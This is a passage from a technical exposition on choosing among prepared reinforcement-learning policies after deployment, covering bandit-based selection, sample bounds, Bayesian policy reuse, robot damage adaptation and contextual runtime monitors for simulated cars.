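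max over ρ and S with at most k members ( min over M ∈ F of (1/H) · E[ J(π₁, M) + … + J(π_H, M) − cT ] )

The low return of an unsuccessful trial already counts in the sum, so c covers only losses that the return leaves out. If H is very large, the trials hardly matter, and a rule that finds the best member brings the result close to the set value. If H is 1, there are no earlier results to learn from, so a set can't guarantee more than a single policy that may randomise.

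The mountain-road example illustrates the cases in between, using four environments: one with all roads open, one with the tunnel shut, one with the pass shut, and one where A and B return 7 and C returns 9. The driver tries each member once and then keeps the best, with c = 0. The table gives his worst-case average return per run.

| Runs in the same environment | C | A and B | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
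| 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 6 | 7 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 6 | 7 | 8.9 |
| Best member known at once | 6 | 7 | 9 |

The three-member set has the highest set value, but it is the worst choice for three runs and second best for five. Extra costs delay its advantage. With c = 9, C alone is at least as good as the other sets for up to 13 runs. For 14 or more, the three-member set is best, and the pair is never the best choice.

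### Giving more trials to promising members

Trying every member equally often wastes trials on members that have already done badly. Deciding how to divide the trials is a multi-armed bandit problem. A common solution puts a confidence interval around each member's average return, with a width roughly proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of trials that member has had. The next trial goes to the member with the highest upper confidence bound, which can be high because the member's average is high or because it has had few trials.

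Engelen and colleagues use this method to choose among the policies they prepared by clustering. At any time, their selector recommends the member with the highest lower bound. It drops members whose upper bounds are clearly below that bound, and it stops when no other member could be better by more than a set tolerance. The width of the intervals depends mainly on how much the observed returns vary, so the selector needs fewer trials when they vary little.

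The selector ran 90 times for each set size, each time with hidden parameter values. In the data-centre problem with ten members, only about half the runs recommended the best member after 10,000 iterations. By then, a wrong recommendation caused minimal loss because the members that the selector still confused had almost equal returns. The share of correct choices therefore greatly understates how well the selector performs.

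The number of trials is a more serious problem. Each trial lasts 100 steps, so 10,000 of them take a million steps, or nearly two years for a controller that acts once a minute. The selector's stopping rule also allows an error of a thousandth of the largest possible return, or about 2.1. That is as large as the gain from the last five members, since going from five members to ten lowered the set's estimated regret by only 2.0.

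Ge and colleagues give a guarantee for the simpler method of running every member for p episodes and keeping the one with the highest average. Suppose that for all but a fraction δ of tasks, some member comes within ε of the optimal return. If episodes last h steps without discounting, and

p ≥ 32h(b + 1)² ln(4/α) / (β − 2b)²

then the chosen member is within ε + β of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ − α. The constant b limits how much the starting state can affect later rewards. The total number of trials is kp, which depends on the size of the set but not on the number of states or actions, because the method only has to compare k averages.

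The guarantee can still require many trials. With 100 steps, b = 1, β = 10 and α = 0.05, each member needs 877 episodes, so a set of three needs 2,631. The tolerance β must be larger than 2b regardless of the number of trials, and a member's long-run average reward must not depend on where it starts. The published proof compares members only in pairs. For a large set, p should grow with the logarithm of k, because every extra member adds another chance of a misleading average.

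### Using predictions made beforehand

A trial of one member can also show how well the others would do. In the four road environments, a driver who knows every policy's return in each of them can start with B. If B returns 9, he keeps it. If it returns 0, the pass is shut, so he switches to A, which returns 10 there. If it returns 7, he switches to C, which returns 9. His lowest average over ten runs is 8.8, which occurs when he has to switch to C. If he tries all three policies, his lowest average is 7.8.

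Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Bayesian Policy Reuse*, extend this idea to noisy results. Before deployment, the designer runs every member in each known type of environment τ and records how often each signal σ occurs. A signal can be the return or anything else that is correlated with it. In a new environment, the selector starts with a probability for each type, its belief, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each trial of a member π:

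new belief in τ ∝ P(σ | τ, π) × old belief in τ

The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The selector then chooses the next member by weighing its expected return under the new belief against the information another trial could provide.

In one example, a robot golfer with four clubs can't measure the distance to the hole and can judge only roughly how far each shot misses. The hole is 179 yards away, and the first shot goes between 20 and 50 yards too far. Of the four distances the robot has practised, 170 yards fits this result best, so the robot switches to the best club for that distance. That club is also the best of the four for 179 yards, and the robot has found it without trying the other two.

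In a larger test, drones searched for poachers at 68 locations in a simulated wildlife reserve, with one prepared policy for each location. Three versions of the selector settled on a policy in about 15 episodes, and a fourth was faster, whereas trying every policy would take 68 episodes. Two other versions failed to settle within 50 episodes, so the speed also depends on the rule for choosing trials. A standard bandit method was slower than the best version because each trial changed its estimate for only one policy.

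This approach requires the designer to run every member in every known type of environment beforehand. *Efficient Bayesian Policy Reuse with a Scalable Observation Model* (2022) adapts the same belief update to deep reinforcement learning.

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, showed that predictions can help even without a list of possible environments. They used a simulator to prepare about 13,000 gaits for an undamaged six-legged robot and recorded the speed of each. They described each gait by the share of time that each leg touches the ground. When the robot is damaged, it does the following:

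1. It tries a gait with a high predicted speed, taking account of how uncertain the prediction is.
2. It measures its actual speed and corrects the predictions for that gait and for similar ones.
3. It stops when a gait reaches more than 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait. Otherwise, it tries another.

If a gait that relies on a broken leg fails, the method lowers its predictions for other gaits that rely on that leg. With a leg shortened, unpowered or missing, or with two legs missing, the robot typically needed eight trials and about a minute to choose a gait. Trying all 13,000 gaits at that rate would take about 30 hours. The chosen gaits reached median speeds of 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, while a standard hand-designed gait reached at most 0.05. The robot didn't have to identify the damage, but the method relies on damage affecting similar gaits in similar ways,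 and on at least one of the prepared gaits still working.

### Monitors that keep switching

A selector can also learn in simulation which member suits which visible conditions, and then switch between members during use. Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, do this for simulated cars. Their monitor looks at the weather, the time of day, the type of road and the distance to other road users. For each controller c, it estimates the probability of breaking a safety rule, such as staying in lane, as

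1 / (1 + exp(−θ_c · x))

where x describes the current conditions and θ_c is a list of learned weights. The monitor picks the controller with the lowest probability. If even that probability is too high, it switches to a slow but safe fallback controller.

During training, the monitor repeatedly tests the combination of controller and conditions for which its estimate is most uncertain. If the formula describes the true probabilities, the extra risk from choosing the wrong controller shrinks at a rate of about log(n)/√n over n training rounds, even in the worst conditions.

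The monitor works best when the controllers have different strengths. In one test, each of 15 controllers had trained in different conditions. Averaging their commands broke the safety rule in more than half of the steering runs and in almost 90% of the runs among traffic and pedestrians. The monitor did much better, even without the fallback. With the fallback, and with up to 30% unnecessary switches to it allowed, the monitor kept to the rule in up to 80% of the steering runs and up to 70% of the traffic runs. But when all the steering controllers had trained in every condition, averaging did slightly better than the monitor without the fallback.

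The monitor must also be able to tell conditions apart. It often failed to distinguish heavy rain at noon from heavy rain at sunset, though this did little harm because the two controllers performed about equally well. A bigger problem arises when no controller suits the conditions. In a test with many such conditions, every method without the fallback broke the rule in more than half of the runs.

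### Harmful trials, changing conditions and hidden rewards

A single trial can lose more reward than a good member could recover later. If entering the closed tunnel wrecks the driver's car, he loses all his later runs, and the long road is the better choice for any H. The cost c in the objective must then depend on both the member and the environment. Starting with the safest member may not help either. The long road returns 6 whether the tunnel is shut, the pass is shut or both are open, so the driver learns nothing about which route to use by trying it.

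The environment may also change after the trials, and the relevant number of runs is then the number between changes. If the roads change every five runs, preparing A and B is better than preparing all three according to the table, although the three have a higher set value. A selector that permanently drops members, like that of Engelen and colleagues, may already have dropped the one needed in the new conditions. A monitor can react to changes that its sensors detect, but the one for cars uses only the current conditions, so it would miss a worn brake that does not show up in its measurements.

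Finally, SMERL's selection method requires a measurement of each trial's return. A simulator provides this, but a robot in the field may have no way to measure it. The walking robot of Cully and colleagues used a depth camera to estimate its own speed. Rosman and colleagues' method can use signals other than reward. In a simulated telephone service, the sequence of the caller's reactions identified the right speech model faster than the final outcome did. But the change that makes a new member necessary can also distort the signal. For example, a robot on ice that estimates its speed from how fast its wheels turn may choose the member that spins them fastest.
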